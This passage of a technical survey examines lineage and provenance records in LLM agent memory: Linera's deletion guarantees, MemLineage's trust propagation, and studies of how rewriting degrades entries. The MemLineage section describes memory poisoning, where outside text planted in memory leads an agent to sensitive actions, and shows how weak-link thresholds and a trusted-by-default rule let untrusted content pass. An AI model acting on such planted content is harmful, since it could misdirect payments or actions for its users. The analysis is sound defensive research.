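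This result provides little information about the stored links. According to the paper's appendix, the system decides which messages are outdated only after a question arrives. A model compares pairs of similar messages with different dates, and if they give different values for what the question asks about, the program drops the earlier one. When Qin and Lu had the system answer from values stored in advance, 33.3% of answers were stale and accuracy fell to 52.6%.

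A larger model for extracting facts reduced the stale rate to 20.4%, but the system still often failed to notice that two messages concerned the same thing. It stored about 20,000 facts under 18,000 keys, so it rarely matched a new value with the old one it should have replaced. Merging similar keys more freely lowered the stale rate to 13.0%, with accuracy at 57.7%. For ordinary conversation, recognising when to create a supersedes link is harder than storing one.

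The opposite mistake, treating an addition as a correction, also occurs. If someone mentions seeing one film in March and another in May, the second message can look like a correction of the first. On questions that require adding up such mentions, removing supposedly outdated messages cut accuracy from 29.3% to 15.2%.

### Joint support with typed links

Provenant Memory could store the claim about the security review with supported-by links to a, b and c and a support count of three. The links and count would be the same whether each source was enough alone or all three were necessary. The alternative-of links do not distinguish these cases, because they connect competing answers, such as "needs a review" and "does not need a review", rather than alternative reasons for the same answer.

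The system also does not link a value to the other values it depends on. If the payments module moves to July, the system can correctly replace the module's release date and still keep the claim that the 12 June release needs a security review, because it has no record that the claim rested partly on the old date. The system also does not support erasure, since it never deletes a value or an observation.

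Either system could express joint support by linking a fact to groups of sources, as why-provenance does with {a, b} and {c}, and deleting the fact once every group has lost a member. The written version of Chalef's talk implements Zep's rule in a few lines of Python that store one set of episodes for each fact, and storing a list of sets instead would take only a few more lines. Deciding which sources belong together is harder, because Graphiti's extraction step returns a flat list of episode numbers and BLIP may find only one of the two groups. A model or a person would have to make that judgment while all the sources are still available.

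## Linera: recording everything the model saw as a source

Graphiti can miss a source when its model draws on background text that the program never links to the new fact. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) describe Linera, a memory store they built for deletion. It links each new entry to everything in the model's context. Suppose a user tells an assistant a new door code. The assistant puts the code in a summary that evening and uses the summary for a profile entry a week later. Deleting the user's message leaves both entries in place, and a program can remove them only if it has a record that they came from the message.

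### The sound rule and the attributed rule

An entry's parents are the sources and older entries that the lineage graph links directly to it. Under Linera's sound rule, the parents include everything in the context when the model wrote the entry: the new messages, any earlier messages shown as background, and every stored entry that the program retrieved. Because the rule records what the model saw, the software that assembles the prompt only has to list what it included. Ameur and colleagues added this to mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, in about 140 lines of code.

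The attributed rule keeps only some of the context. In the experiments, it kept the three items whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were closest to the new entry's.

In the running example, the sound rule makes all four sources parents of the entry about the security review, including d, the message about lunch. The attributed rule might well keep only a, b and c, which would be right. But if the context had also contained another message about reviews, the rule could have kept that message instead of the ticket, because the ticket does not mention reviews.

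If the model also writes "The team is having lunch on 12 June" in the same call, the sound rule gives this entry the same four parents as the entry about the review. The record therefore links the lunch message to both entries in the same way.

In return, the sound rule can capture indirect influence. In an earlier example, a manager's message in March led to a standing instruction, which affected the wording of an entry in June. If the agent stored the instruction as an entry with the manager's message as a parent, the message is an ancestor of everything the model later writes with that instruction in its context.

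### The context-confinement lemma

Ameur and colleagues prove that a source can influence only its descendants in the lineage graph. They treat the model's output as a function of its context, its weights and the random choices it makes while writing, and assume the sources are independent of one another. Under these assumptions, for any source s, the content of everything except s and its descendants is independent of the content of s.

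The proof goes through the items in the order the agent stored them. Any source other than s is independent of s by assumption. If an entry does not descend from s, none of its parents is s or descends from s. Those parents made up the entry's whole context, and they are independent of s by the earlier steps. The weights and the random choices are also independent of s, so the entry is too.

Ameur and colleagues name three ways information can remain after a deletion. The model may have learned it in training, someone may have copied the text out of the system before the deletion, or another source may contain the same information, for example if the user mentions the door code twice. In the running example, if the colleague wrote c after reading the ticket, deleting the ticket leaves part of its content in c.

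The proof has another gap because it takes the choice of context as given. In the experiments, the program retrieves the three most similar stored entries before the model writes. Suppose an entry made from s ranks fourth. The new entry is then not a descendant of s, but if the content of s had been different, the fourth entry might have ranked third and changed the context. The new entry reveals very little about s this way, since s affects only which entries the program retrieves. Closing the gap completely would mean counting as a parent every entry that the search compared, which could be the whole store.

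The rule also depends on the software having access to the whole prompt. If a tool read the agent's memory by another route, the software would record no link.

### What an attacker can recover after a deletion

Linera encrypts each derived entry with a key computed from the keys of all the entry's parents. To forget a source, it alters its master secret so that nobody can compute that source's key again. Every descendant then becomes unreadable, even in old backups, without Linera having to find it. Ameur and colleagues proved that someone who later steals all the files and the current keys learns nothing about the deleted content, though the lineage graph stays readable.

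In the notation for database queries, this treats the parents as the product abcd, in which even the lunch message is necessary.

Ameur and colleagues ran their experiments on LoCoMo, a collection of long two-person conversations, each spread over many sessions. After each session, a model received the session's turns (single messages) and three earlier entries retrieved from memory, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, wrote 967 entries from five conversations (2,795 turns). Qwen2.5-7B wrote 2,229 entries from all ten conversations (5,953 turns). In a separate run, the larger model read only four turns at a time and no earlier entries, and wrote 4,172 entries.

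The researchers added turns containing secrets, such as invented door codes. They then deleted those turns and counted how many secrets an attacker with all the files and current keys could still learn something about.

| Method of deletion | 1.5B model, whole sessions (35 secrets) | 7B model, whole sessions (71 secrets) | 7B model, four-turn windows (71 secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion of the message | 35 | 70 | 70 |
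| A separate key for each item | 22 | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate keys make the deleted message unreadable but leave the entries the model wrote from it readable. The zeros for the sound rule are almost guaranteed, because each secret appeared in a single turn and every entry written with that turn in the context became unreadable. They show that the software works, but the test did not include secrets that people repeat. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a benchmark that also deletes summaries by following recorded links, similarly calls deletion with complete provenance an idealized upper bound.

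Under the attributed rule, the attacker learned the topic of a secret, such as that there was a new door code, but not the code itself. In the smaller model's run, this happened because the rule missed the turn containing the secret when the model included that turn in a summary. A summary of a whole session may not closely resemble any one turn. With four-turn windows, the rule can leave out at most one turn, which probably explains why nothing leaked.

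Better attribution would reduce such misses but not eliminate them. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence of a model's output with the best-matching stretch of each input. For 84.5% of sentences, this gave a higher similarity than comparing the sentence with whole documents. But on answers from three models, the method identified the right type of source (the user's question, a web page or the model's own knowledge) for only 66% to 79% of sentences.

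### How fan-in grows

In the smaller model's run, an entry had about 25 parents on average, roughly the 22 turns of a session plus the three retrieved entries. Those three also had parents, some of which were retrieved entries too. An entry's fan-in, counting all the original turns it descended from, averaged 167. Each turn was an ancestor of 58 entries on average.

Both numbers tend to grow with the agent's history. In a synthetic store of 100,000 items where new entries drew on older ones, a message had a median of 13,023 descendants. In a store of the same size where entries drew only on sources, the median was nine.

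Fan-in determines how much a deletion removes. Under the sound rule, an entry with f sources survives only if nobody deletes any of them. If each source is deleted independently with probability p, the probability that the entry survives is

(1 − p)ᶠ.

When p is 1%, an entry with four sources survives with probability 0.99⁴ = 0.961, so an agent loses 3.9% of such entries. It loses about half of the entries with 69 sources and about 77% of those with 147.

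The measurements come close to this law. With the larger model and four-turn windows, entries had 3.8 sources on average, and deleting a random 1% of turns removed 3.8% of entries. With whole sessions and retrieved entries, the same deletion removed 73.0% of entries, while the law predicts 77.2%.

The average fan-in for whole sessions was 181.5. If every entry had that many sources, the loss would be 84%. The prediction is lower because it applies the law to each actual entry and averages the results, and entries from early in a conversation have fewer sources and survive more often. The remaining four-point gap may be due to chance. Entries that share sources disappear together, so the result depends heavily on which turns are deleted, and Ameur and colleagues averaged only three random selections.

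They also recalculated the smaller model's losses for other ways of writing entries. If the model had seen the original turns of the retrieved sessions instead of entries made from them, deleting 1% of turns would have removed 59.7% of entries, compared with 74.8% in the actual run. If it had seen only the current session, the loss would have been 18.9%. Reducing the number of turns behind each prompt therefore lowers the loss much more than removing the chains of entries.

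Even the attributed rule, with three parents per entry, lost 19.4%, because a parent can be an older entry with many ancestors.

### Small contexts and rewritten entries

The simplest way to keep lineage narrow is to show the model less text at a time. Ameur and colleagues tested this with the 1.5B model on two conversations, using the sound rule. The agent answered 60 questions from its derived entries alone. In the table, F1 measures how closely the words in its answers match those in the reference answers, out of 100.

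| Text in the model's context | Model calls | Average fan-in | Entries lost when 1% of turns are deleted | F1 before deletion | F1 after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 409 | 2.0 | 2.0% | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| 4 turns | 214 | 3.8 | 3.9% | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| 8 turns | 116 | 7.0 | 7.0% | 20.7 | 21.6 |
| 16 turns | 70 | 11.7 | 12.0% | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Whole session and three retrieved entries | 38 | 126.2 | 64.4% | 12.9 | 10.5 |

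Differences of a point or two mean little with so few questions, but small windows clearly did not make the answers worse. With the 7B model and 1,323 questions, F1 was 31.8 for four-turn windows and 27.8 for whole sessions. *TiMem* (2026), a memory system that used GPT-4o-mini to write its entries, also did better with less text per entry. Its F1 on LoCoMo fell from 54.4 to 46.9 as the text behind each basic entry grew from one exchange to eight. But TiMem then merges these entries into daily, weekly and monthly summaries, so its higher-level entries still have a large fan-in.

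The other remedy is re-derivation, in which the model rewrites the lost entries from the remaining sources. If someone deletes the lunch message in the running example, the model rereads a, b and c and probably writes much the same entry about the review. With the 7B model and whole sessions, deleting 1% of turns lowered F1 from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the entries for 169 sessions raised it to 27.9. With four-turn windows, F1 fell only to 30.7, and rewriting the entries for 57 windows restored it to 31.8. These scores cover only questions whose evidence was not deleted.

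Re-derivation worked even when deleting 10% of turns had removed every entry written from whole sessions. It raised F1 from 2.0 to 27.3, but the model had to rewrite the entries for all 272 sessions. An agent can re-derive entries only if it has kept the original messages.

Small windows need more model calls, so *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) used a window size of 40, even though it also got good results with smaller ones. Small windows also make models copy details, including secrets, more often. With two-turn windows and a separate key for each item, all 11 secrets in the two conversations leaked, compared with seven for whole sessions.

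A narrow context also prevents the model from combining sources that are far apart. If ten messages separate the ticket from the policy, a model that reads four messages at a time can write the entry about the review only from the chat message. The agent could still store the ticket and the policy as separate entries and combine them when someone asks about the release, which may be why the LoCoMo scores did not drop. But an agent that has to notice the need for a review without being asked would do worse.

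### When almost everything is a parent

The sound rule can link nearly everything to everything else under ordinary settings. By default, mem0 shows its model the last ten messages along with the entries it retrieves. In a test with 60 messages, deleting those that contained secrets left only 3 of 130 entries readable.

Security investigators met the same problem in ordinary software and called it dependence explosion. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, gives an example in which an administrator finds a malicious file that came through a web browser. The log links the file to all 225 of the browser's network connections, only one of which delivered it. The researchers split each program's run into units that handle one request or event each, and separately recorded when one unit passed data to another. In three case studies, this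 made the dependence graphs 41 times smaller on average. Four-turn windows use much the same idea, but a browser's requests are largely independent, whereas related messages in a conversation may fall into different windows.

*Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) showed that no program can always find the smallest record that includes every source with a possible effect on the result, even for queries in a fairly simple database language. The paper's methods therefore include some inputs that have no effect. A language model is much harder to analyse than a query, so a record of its sources that is certain to be complete will usually contain many irrelevant ones.

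Irrelevant parents can also restrict who may use an entry. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that, much like the sound rule, records retrieved entries and visible sources as parents of a new entry. An agent may read the new entry only if it may read all of its parents. If only two agents may read the lunch message, only those two may read the entry about the security review. If no agent may read all the parents, only the agent that wrote the entry can read it.

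*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) mentions a way to shorten the list without guessing. A program finds the messages that influenced the model's response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. In the running example, it could select a, b and c, and the lunch message would no longer be a parent of the rewritten entry. The selection still depends on the full context, so a little information can leak, as with retrieval. A bad selection may make the entry worse, but the list of what the model read for the second version is still complete.

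Without such a step, the sound rule provides little information about individual entries. The 7B model wrote its 2,229 entries in 272 sessions, and all entries from one session have the same parents. From the record, an auditor can learn which session an entry came from and which older entries the model had read, but not which of the session's roughly 22 turns influenced the entry.

The record is still useful as a list of candidate sources, since an auditor can rule out almost anything not on it and test the listed ones with methods such as BLIP or ContextCite.

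## MemLineage: weighting the links and dropping the weak ones

A list of everything the model saw can include many texts that contributed nothing to the entry. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tries to narrow the list by giving each link a weight for how much the source influenced the entry, then ignoring links at or below a threshold. The system is meant to defend against memory poisoning, in which someone gets harmful text into an agent's memory so that the agent acts on it later. It therefore uses lineage mainly to decide which entries an agent may rely on for a sensitive action, such as sending money.

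Suppose the lunch message (d) in the running example came from an outside caterer. If every link counts, the entry about the security review descends from an outside source, and the agent can't use it to justify anything sensitive. If the link from d has a low weight, MemLineage drops that link and the entry stays usable.

### The stored record

For each entry, MemLineage stores the text, an identifier, the writer, the time, a list of parents with a weight for each, and a trust level. The levels are 0 (trusted), 1 (derived from trusted material), 2 (derived from untrusted material) and 3 (external). The record also contains a hash of the original source and a hash of the model's context. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that does not reveal the text itself. An auditor can use the context hash to verify a copy of the prompt, but not to recover a lost one. The record holds only one source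 hash, so the parent list matters more for an entry with several sources.

The writer signs the record with a private key. The signature covers every other field, so it becomes invalid if anyone changes the text, a parent or a weight. The program then adds a hash of the identifier and signature to an append-only log. It combines all the hashes in the log into a single value, which changes if anyone alters or removes an earlier hash. To delete an entry, the program adds a deletion marker and leaves the old hash in place. Writing a record took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one took less than 0.1, not counting model calls. *MutMem* (2026), a later paper on agent memory, treats signatures and logs of this kind as prior art.

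A valid signature proves that someone with the writer's key signed exactly this record, but not that the parent list is complete or the weights are right. If the software leaves the ticket (a) off the list, the agent signs the incomplete record and the signature is still valid.

A signature can even indicate the wrong author, because the host program may hold keys for both the user and the agent. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, an agent summarized an outside supplier's document in one session and read only the summary in the next. The summary carried the user's signature, although the user hadn't written it. With signatures alone, the summary had no parents and counted as trusted, whereas MemLineage kept its link to the document and treated it as external.

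### Three ways to weight a link

The simplest method gives every candidate parent a weight of 1. This is close to the sound rule that Ameur and colleagues used in Linera, but how close depends on how the software collects the candidates. MemLineage's add-on for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, takes them from the most recent retrieval. If the agent retrieves the ticket, then finds the policy (b) in a second search before writing the entry, the ticket would apparently not be a candidate.

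The second method uses another language model, the judge, to score from 0 to 1 how much each candidate influenced the entry. This takes one extra model call per entry. The judge reads at most 20 candidates and about 2,000 characters of each, so it could not score all the parents of a typical Linera entry, which had about 25 in one run. The method also doesn't remove a source to see what changes, so the chat message (c) could get a high score just because its wording is similar to the entry's.

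The third method adds up the writing model's attention to each candidate. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not give. Ouyang and Hou chose an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for this method but left the measurements to later work.

Other research suggests that attention would be hard to combine with a fixed threshold. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) used averaged attention from models including Qwen2.5-7B to trace statements in conversations back to earlier messages. It reports that attention scores are typically between 0.01 and 0.15. At those scores, a threshold of 0.3 would remove nearly every link. MemLineage's formula adds attention across the model's layers and heads (the parallel units that compute attention) instead of averaging it. The resulting weights would be larger, but they could exceed 1, and MemLineage defines them as lying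 between 0 and 1.

Plain averages are also an unreliable measure of influence. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, improved on them by learning how much to rely on each head. They removed random parts of the input in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and fitted the heads' coefficients to the effects. The resulting scores predicted the effects of removals about as well as methods that run many removals for every new text. But the training rewarded only correlation with those effects, which multiplying all the scores by ten would not change, so a score of 0.3 has no fixed meaning.

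### The propagation rule and the persistence theorem

MemLineage calculates the trust level of a new entry m from its parents:

trust(m) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of m and w(p, m) > τ }

Here w(p, m) is the weight of the link and τ is the threshold. Higher levels are less trusted, so the entry gets the worst level among its strongly linked parents. The weight determines only whether a link counts. With a threshold of 0.3, a parent with weight 0.31 affects the result as much as one with weight 0.9.

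Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust persists along strong links. If every link in a chain from a source at level 2 or 3 has a weight above τ, the entry at the end of the chain is also at level 2 or 3. In their proof, the first entry after the source has a strong parent at level 2 or higher, so the maximum can't be lower than 2. The same reasoning then applies to each later entry in turn.

The theorem applies only when every link in the chain has a weight above τ. Distrust may still reach the entries after a weaker link by another route, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't show that the weights are accurate.

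Comparing each weight with the threshold separately avoids the error that comes from multiplying influence scores along a chain, but whether a source counts can then depend on how many others the model merged with it. In the earlier chain of ten rewrites with 11 necessary sources, each rewrite has two equally necessary inputs with a Shapley value of 1/2 each, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps every link. If a rewrite merges four equally necessary texts, each gets 1/4 and the same threshold drops all four.

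In the running example, the ticket and the policy each have a Shapley value of 1/6 and the chat message has 2/3, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps only the chat message. Suppose the ticket is external because it came from an outside supplier, while the policy and the chat message are trusted. MemLineage then labels the entry trusted, which is defensible because the chat message is enough on its own. But if the colleague withdraws the message, the entry depends on the ticket and the policy, and should count as external. The label in the signed record is then wrong, although an auditor can still find the ticket and its low weight there.

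Lowering the threshold to 0.1 keeps all three links, so the entry is labelled external from the start, even while the trusted chat message is enough on its own. The formula ab + c would give the right label in both situations.

### Threshold and chain length

To examine longer chains, Ouyang and Hou assumed that the judge's scores fall with each rewrite. Link k has the weight

0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹,

which gives 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22 for the first five links. A threshold of 0.3 keeps four links and loses the fifth. If the chain starts from an external document, the first four entries are external. The fifth has no strong parent left, and MemLineage marks it as trusted. Anything the model later writes from the fifth entry alone is trusted too.

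The table shows whether the external label reached the last entry in their test.

| Threshold | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.9 or higher | no | no | no | no |

Raising the threshold makes the system more permissive because fewer links can pass on distrust. Ouyang and Hou conclude that developers should set the threshold for the longest chain they expect. They recommend at most 0.1 for chains of five links, but under their schedule any value below 0.216 would work. Their figure is lower because they tested no thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3. With a constant weight of 1, the label survives at any chain length if the threshold is below 1.

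Ouyang and Hou scripted the falling scores rather than getting them from a model, so the table follows from the formula alone. They call the schedule realistic but give no measurements to support it. It is not obvious why a judge would score the fifth link lower than the first, since it compares each entry with its immediate parents, and a summary of a summary can stay very close to the text it came from.

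Real scores could still break a chain even if they don't fall steadily. If each link independently has a 90% chance of scoring above the threshold, a five-link chain stays intact only 59% of the time. Choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing how often a real judge misses a link. MemLineage blocked every attack in the paper's main test, but that test used constant weights, so it provides no evidence that the system can safely ignore weak links.

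### When no link is strong

When no parent has a weight above the threshold, the formula has nothing to take the maximum of, and MemLineage marks the entry as trusted by default. Ouyang and Hou argue that the system shouldn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they acknowledge that this default is the most permissive choice for sensitive actions.

The default treats an entry's source as good when there is no evidence about it. An entry the user typed, an entry whose parents the software failed to record, and an entry that merges many outside documents with small individual weights can all end up at level 0. If a network fault breaks the connection to the judge, the program assigns the link a low weight, which the paper describes as the safe response. Unless the threshold is even lower, this drops the link and makes the entry more trusted.

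The fail-closed alternative marks an entry as untrusted when no link is strong. It would prevent these mistakes but would also block some legitimate actions. A related strict setting blocks any sensitive action based on an entry without parents. Ouyang and Hou conclude that it would block one of four harmless tasks, in which the user had stored a direct instruction to send an email. The instruction has no parents because it is a source. The user would have to confirm it again or link it to a trusted parent.

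Failing closed helps only when all the links are weak. In the example with the external ticket, the chat message has a strong link, so the fail-closed default never applies and the entry is still trusted. For such cases, Ouyang and Hou suggest setting the threshold to zero, so that an untrusted parent with any positive weight counts. But if the judge gives the lunch message a weight of 0.02, the caterer's email counts again. Unless the judge gives irrelevant sources a weight of exactly zero, this setting loses most of the benefit of weights.

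### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Tang and colleagues keep a link if its score is at least 85% of the highest score among the same message's parents. This threshold adjusts to the scale of the scores, and the rule always keeps at least one link, so it needs no default. But it keeps a link even when the model wrote something from its training and no source had much influence. In the running example, with Shapley values as scores, the rule would again keep only the link to the chat message.

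Their results show the value of tracing one step at a time. In simulated customer-service conversations, applying averaged attention once to the whole conversation found 15% of the original sources behind a statement, on average across four small models, while tracing each intermediate message back in turn found 87%. For sources at least four steps and ten messages back, the figures were 0.4% and 96%. The individual links were less accurate, with an F1 of 52.5 out of 100. Language models wrote nearly all the reference answers, though people checked a sample.

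Wang and colleagues' MAP-Graph uses fixed penalties to reduce trust for rewriting, rather than estimating influence. It subtracts 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for each further transformation, up to a total of 0.65, and multiplies the result by five other factors, such as whether the reader has permission. These penalties are easy to predict, but a careful summary loses as much trust as a careless one.

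Ouyang and Hou also describe a narrower check that needs no influence weights. Before a sensitive action, the program checks whether each value the agent wants to use comes from a source allowed to supply that kind of value. The recipient of a payment, for example, may come from a trusted bill but not from an outside note in the same context. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and outside material, a rule that judged the context as a whole allowed none of the legitimate actions. Checking each value allowed nine of them and blocked every unauthorized value. The test data already identified the trusted sources, but a real system would have to label them as the information arrived. The check also suits names, amounts and dates better than a conclusion such as "needs a security review", which the model may have put together from several texts.

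## Repeated rewriting experiments: what survives in an entry

Each time a model rewrites a memory entry, it may drop a condition, a name or a qualifier such as "probably", even though the lineage record still lists the entry's sources correctly. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much content disappears this way, and their results differ widely.

### Correct sources, worse memories

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied entries that hold lessons from past work. Its main test, ARC-AGI Stream, gives an agent a series of puzzles. For each, the agent must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples. A program generates the puzzles from known families and can supply a correct solution to each, so a bad lesson can't be blamed on a wrong solution. A model updates a set of written lessons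 as the solutions arrive, and the agent then solves puzzles with those lessons in its context.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 33 puzzles and then tried the same puzzles again. An epoch is one pass through the puzzles. The figures cover ten runs.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after 1 epoch | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
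| Lessons after 10 epochs | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one epoch, average accuracy had barely changed, but the model failed the same 11 puzzles in every run. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have made it more reliable on some puzzles and prevented it from solving others. By the tenth epoch, its accuracy on the puzzles it could still solve had also fallen, to about 64%.

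The researchers chose these puzzles because the model had solved each at least half the time without memory. That choice probably inflates the 58.5% a little, but it doesn't inflate the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

The schedule of updates also mattered. On a set of 19 puzzles, lessons that the model wrote in a single pass over all the solutions gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, against 55.8% for lessons it updated as the solutions arrived. (The paper's abstract and text disagree about the drop in an earlier run on these puzzles, giving the failure rate as 54% and 46%, so the ten-run averages are a better guide.)

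### Rewriting entries, adding entries and keeping the originals

To find out which part of the updating causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could see and do. GPT-5.4 received 400 solved puzzles one at a time, had to update its memory after each, and then attempted puzzles from the same families. Without memory, it solved 38.6%.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
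|---|---|
| It could rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| It could only add entries, and saw the existing ones | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete entries, and saw the existing ones | 64.0% |
| It could only add entries, and did not see the existing ones | 70.0% |
| No lessons, only the original solutions | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' table doesn't clearly support their claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Forbidding it raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the existing entries as well raised it by another 20. The first gain could be chance, because the standard deviation between runs was also 6.8 points for the first row, and the paper gives none for the three middle rows. The evidence that accuracy rose overall is stronger than the evidence for which step did the most damage.

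Even the best restricted version scored 6.6 points below the original solutions. It involved no rewriting and no older entries, so the gap probably comes from what the model lost when it first turned a solution into a lesson.

That version also has the simplest lineage, because each entry has exactly one source and no older entry as a parent. But it isn't practical for long, because a model that isn't shown its existing entries can't avoid duplicating them. When given eight puzzles at a time, such a model wrote 4.8 times as many entries as one that was shown them, and it eventually ran out of context. Showing the model its old entries did no clear harm at that batch size, perhaps because it made only 50 updates instead of 400.

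The faults in the entries were mostly distortions. The model merged lessons from different families of puzzles, dropped exceptions, and confidently stated wrong procedures. In a household simulation, lessons about picking up and placing an object misled the agent on tasks that required cleaning it first. In a shopping simulation, the researchers raised the success rate by removing one entry that had led the agent to click "Next" repeatedly instead of "Buy Now".

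An automatic search for a better prompt recovered part of the lost accuracy, raising it from 47.9% to 66.3% with one damaged memory. The best prompt instructed the model to treat its stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

Stronger models had the same trouble when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still a net gain, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ended at 18%, ten points below its score without memory. Each peak is the best of several measurements on only 50 puzzles, so some decline afterwards would be likely by chance. GPT-5.5 is no longer among OpenAI's strongest models.

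### Which details disappear

Success on puzzles measures whether a memory is useful, but it doesn't show which details were lost. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked those losses directly in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word invented news article about a library renovation and asked it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains and counted how many of 26 details were still present.

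On average, 8.8 details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the text then settled at around 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain, and amounts of money and other quantities usually survived. Mention of the city council survived in about half of the chains, 35% of the dates survived, and people's names survived moderately often. Percentages, quotations, claims and hedges each survived less than 25% of the time. Half of the claims and hedges were gone after one step.

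A count of surviving details can still overstate how much of the original meaning survives. In the article, a councilman who voted against the renovation points out that a parks project in 2019 went 40% over budget. In a final version that the researchers showed to readers, the library project itself faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". The figure survived but moved to a different project, and with the councilman gone, a critic's warning reads like an established risk. The final version also says that construction starts in January 2024, although the article gives only the month.

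Another text in the study, a short post about changing jobs, gives 15 March as the writer's last day at the old company. By the end of the chain, 15 March is the start date of the new job, and the post also includes a new list of preferred neighbourhoods and a new requirement to live near a light rail line. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the information in the news article as deleted, with little replacement, but the changes to this post suggest that the model also added details.

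Repeated rewriting also changed how confident the text sounded. The researchers wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely cautious to absolutely certain, and had a model score their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after repeated rewriting they were all close to 4.4. One cautious version included the phrase that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". Its final rewrite referred to recent research suggesting that the calorie savings are typically offset by what people eat later in the day, although the original cited no such research.

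This convergence is worse for an agent's memory than a general drift towards certainty would be. If every entry ends up sounding moderately confident, a reader can't tell from an entry's wording whether it began as a rumour or a rule.

Readers of the final versions did not always notice the changes. Those who read the rewritten library article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original, and they did rate it as less informative. But readers found the rewritten sweetener texts more credible than the originals, with ratings rising from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 7 for a cautious text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for an assertive one. Style may explain part of that increase, since the originals were deliberately extreme and rather clumsy.

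### A chain that loses almost nothing

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, got a very different result. Each text was a work handover containing 12 invented facts, such as who owned a ticket, a deadline, or a rule about the order of a migration. A model had to reissue the complete handover six times, seeing only the previous message each time. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts remained at the end, whether the messages were in ordinary prose or in one of several structured formats. Asking the model to analyse the handover at each step before passing it on made no measurable difference.

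The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B preserved between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. With a fixed set of labelled fields, it lost many facts at the first step, when it sorted the prose into the fields, but the text then changed less than in any other format.

Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced a ticket owner's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often in chains without the replacement.

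### What separates the results

The number of steps explains little of the difference. In ordinary prose, Zeng's stronger model lost 0.4 percentage points between the first and sixth messages. At that rate, it would lose about eight points over 100 steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains lost two thirds of the details, and half of the hedges immediately.

The instruction seems more important, since the model had to keep everything in one experiment and only the important parts in the other. A model that has to pick out the important parts 100 times in a row will keep leaving things out until the text is so short that little remains to cut. Zeng similarly suggests that the large losses in other studies arise where each step has to transform the text. Zhang and colleagues asked for the biggest transformation, since their model had to generalise from solutions and fit each lesson in with earlier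 ones.

This is still an inference, because the studies also used different models and texts. A proper test would run the same article through the same model under both instructions. Zeng's facts were also mostly of kinds that survive rewriting better, such as names, numbers and rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a "probably" or an "according to" would survive six faithful copies.

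Memory systems mostly give the lossy kind of instruction, with prompts that ask a model to merge, shorten and update entries. If an agent only needed an exact copy of an old entry, the program could leave the file unchanged.

### Correct links, changed wording

Suppose the agent in the running example writes its entry with a reason attached, and a model then tidies it up three times:

1. "The 12 June release needs a security review because it includes the payments module."
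2. "The June release needs a security review because of payments."
3. "June releases need a security review."
4. "Releases need a security review."

Every version derives from the ticket (a), the policy (b) and the chat message (c), and a carefully built memory store would keep links to all three through each rewrite. The fourth version's links are correct, but the sources don't support a rule about all releases. The policy covers only releases with the payments module, and the ticket and chat message concern only one release.

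A derivation link between a memory entry and its source remains true after a rewrite because it records a past event, but the source may no longer support the entry's new wording. Databases avoid this problem because a row with a changed value counts as a different row, with its own provenance formula. In a memory store, an entry can keep its old formula after a model changes its text.

None of the rules for deleting entries would catch this, because the ticket, the policy and the message all still exist. Influence weights like those in MemLineage wouldn't reveal it either, since a source can strongly influence a sentence that misstates it.

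In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a complete lineage record would have shown harmful lessons that came only from correct solutions. An auditor who checked only source quality would have approved those lessons.

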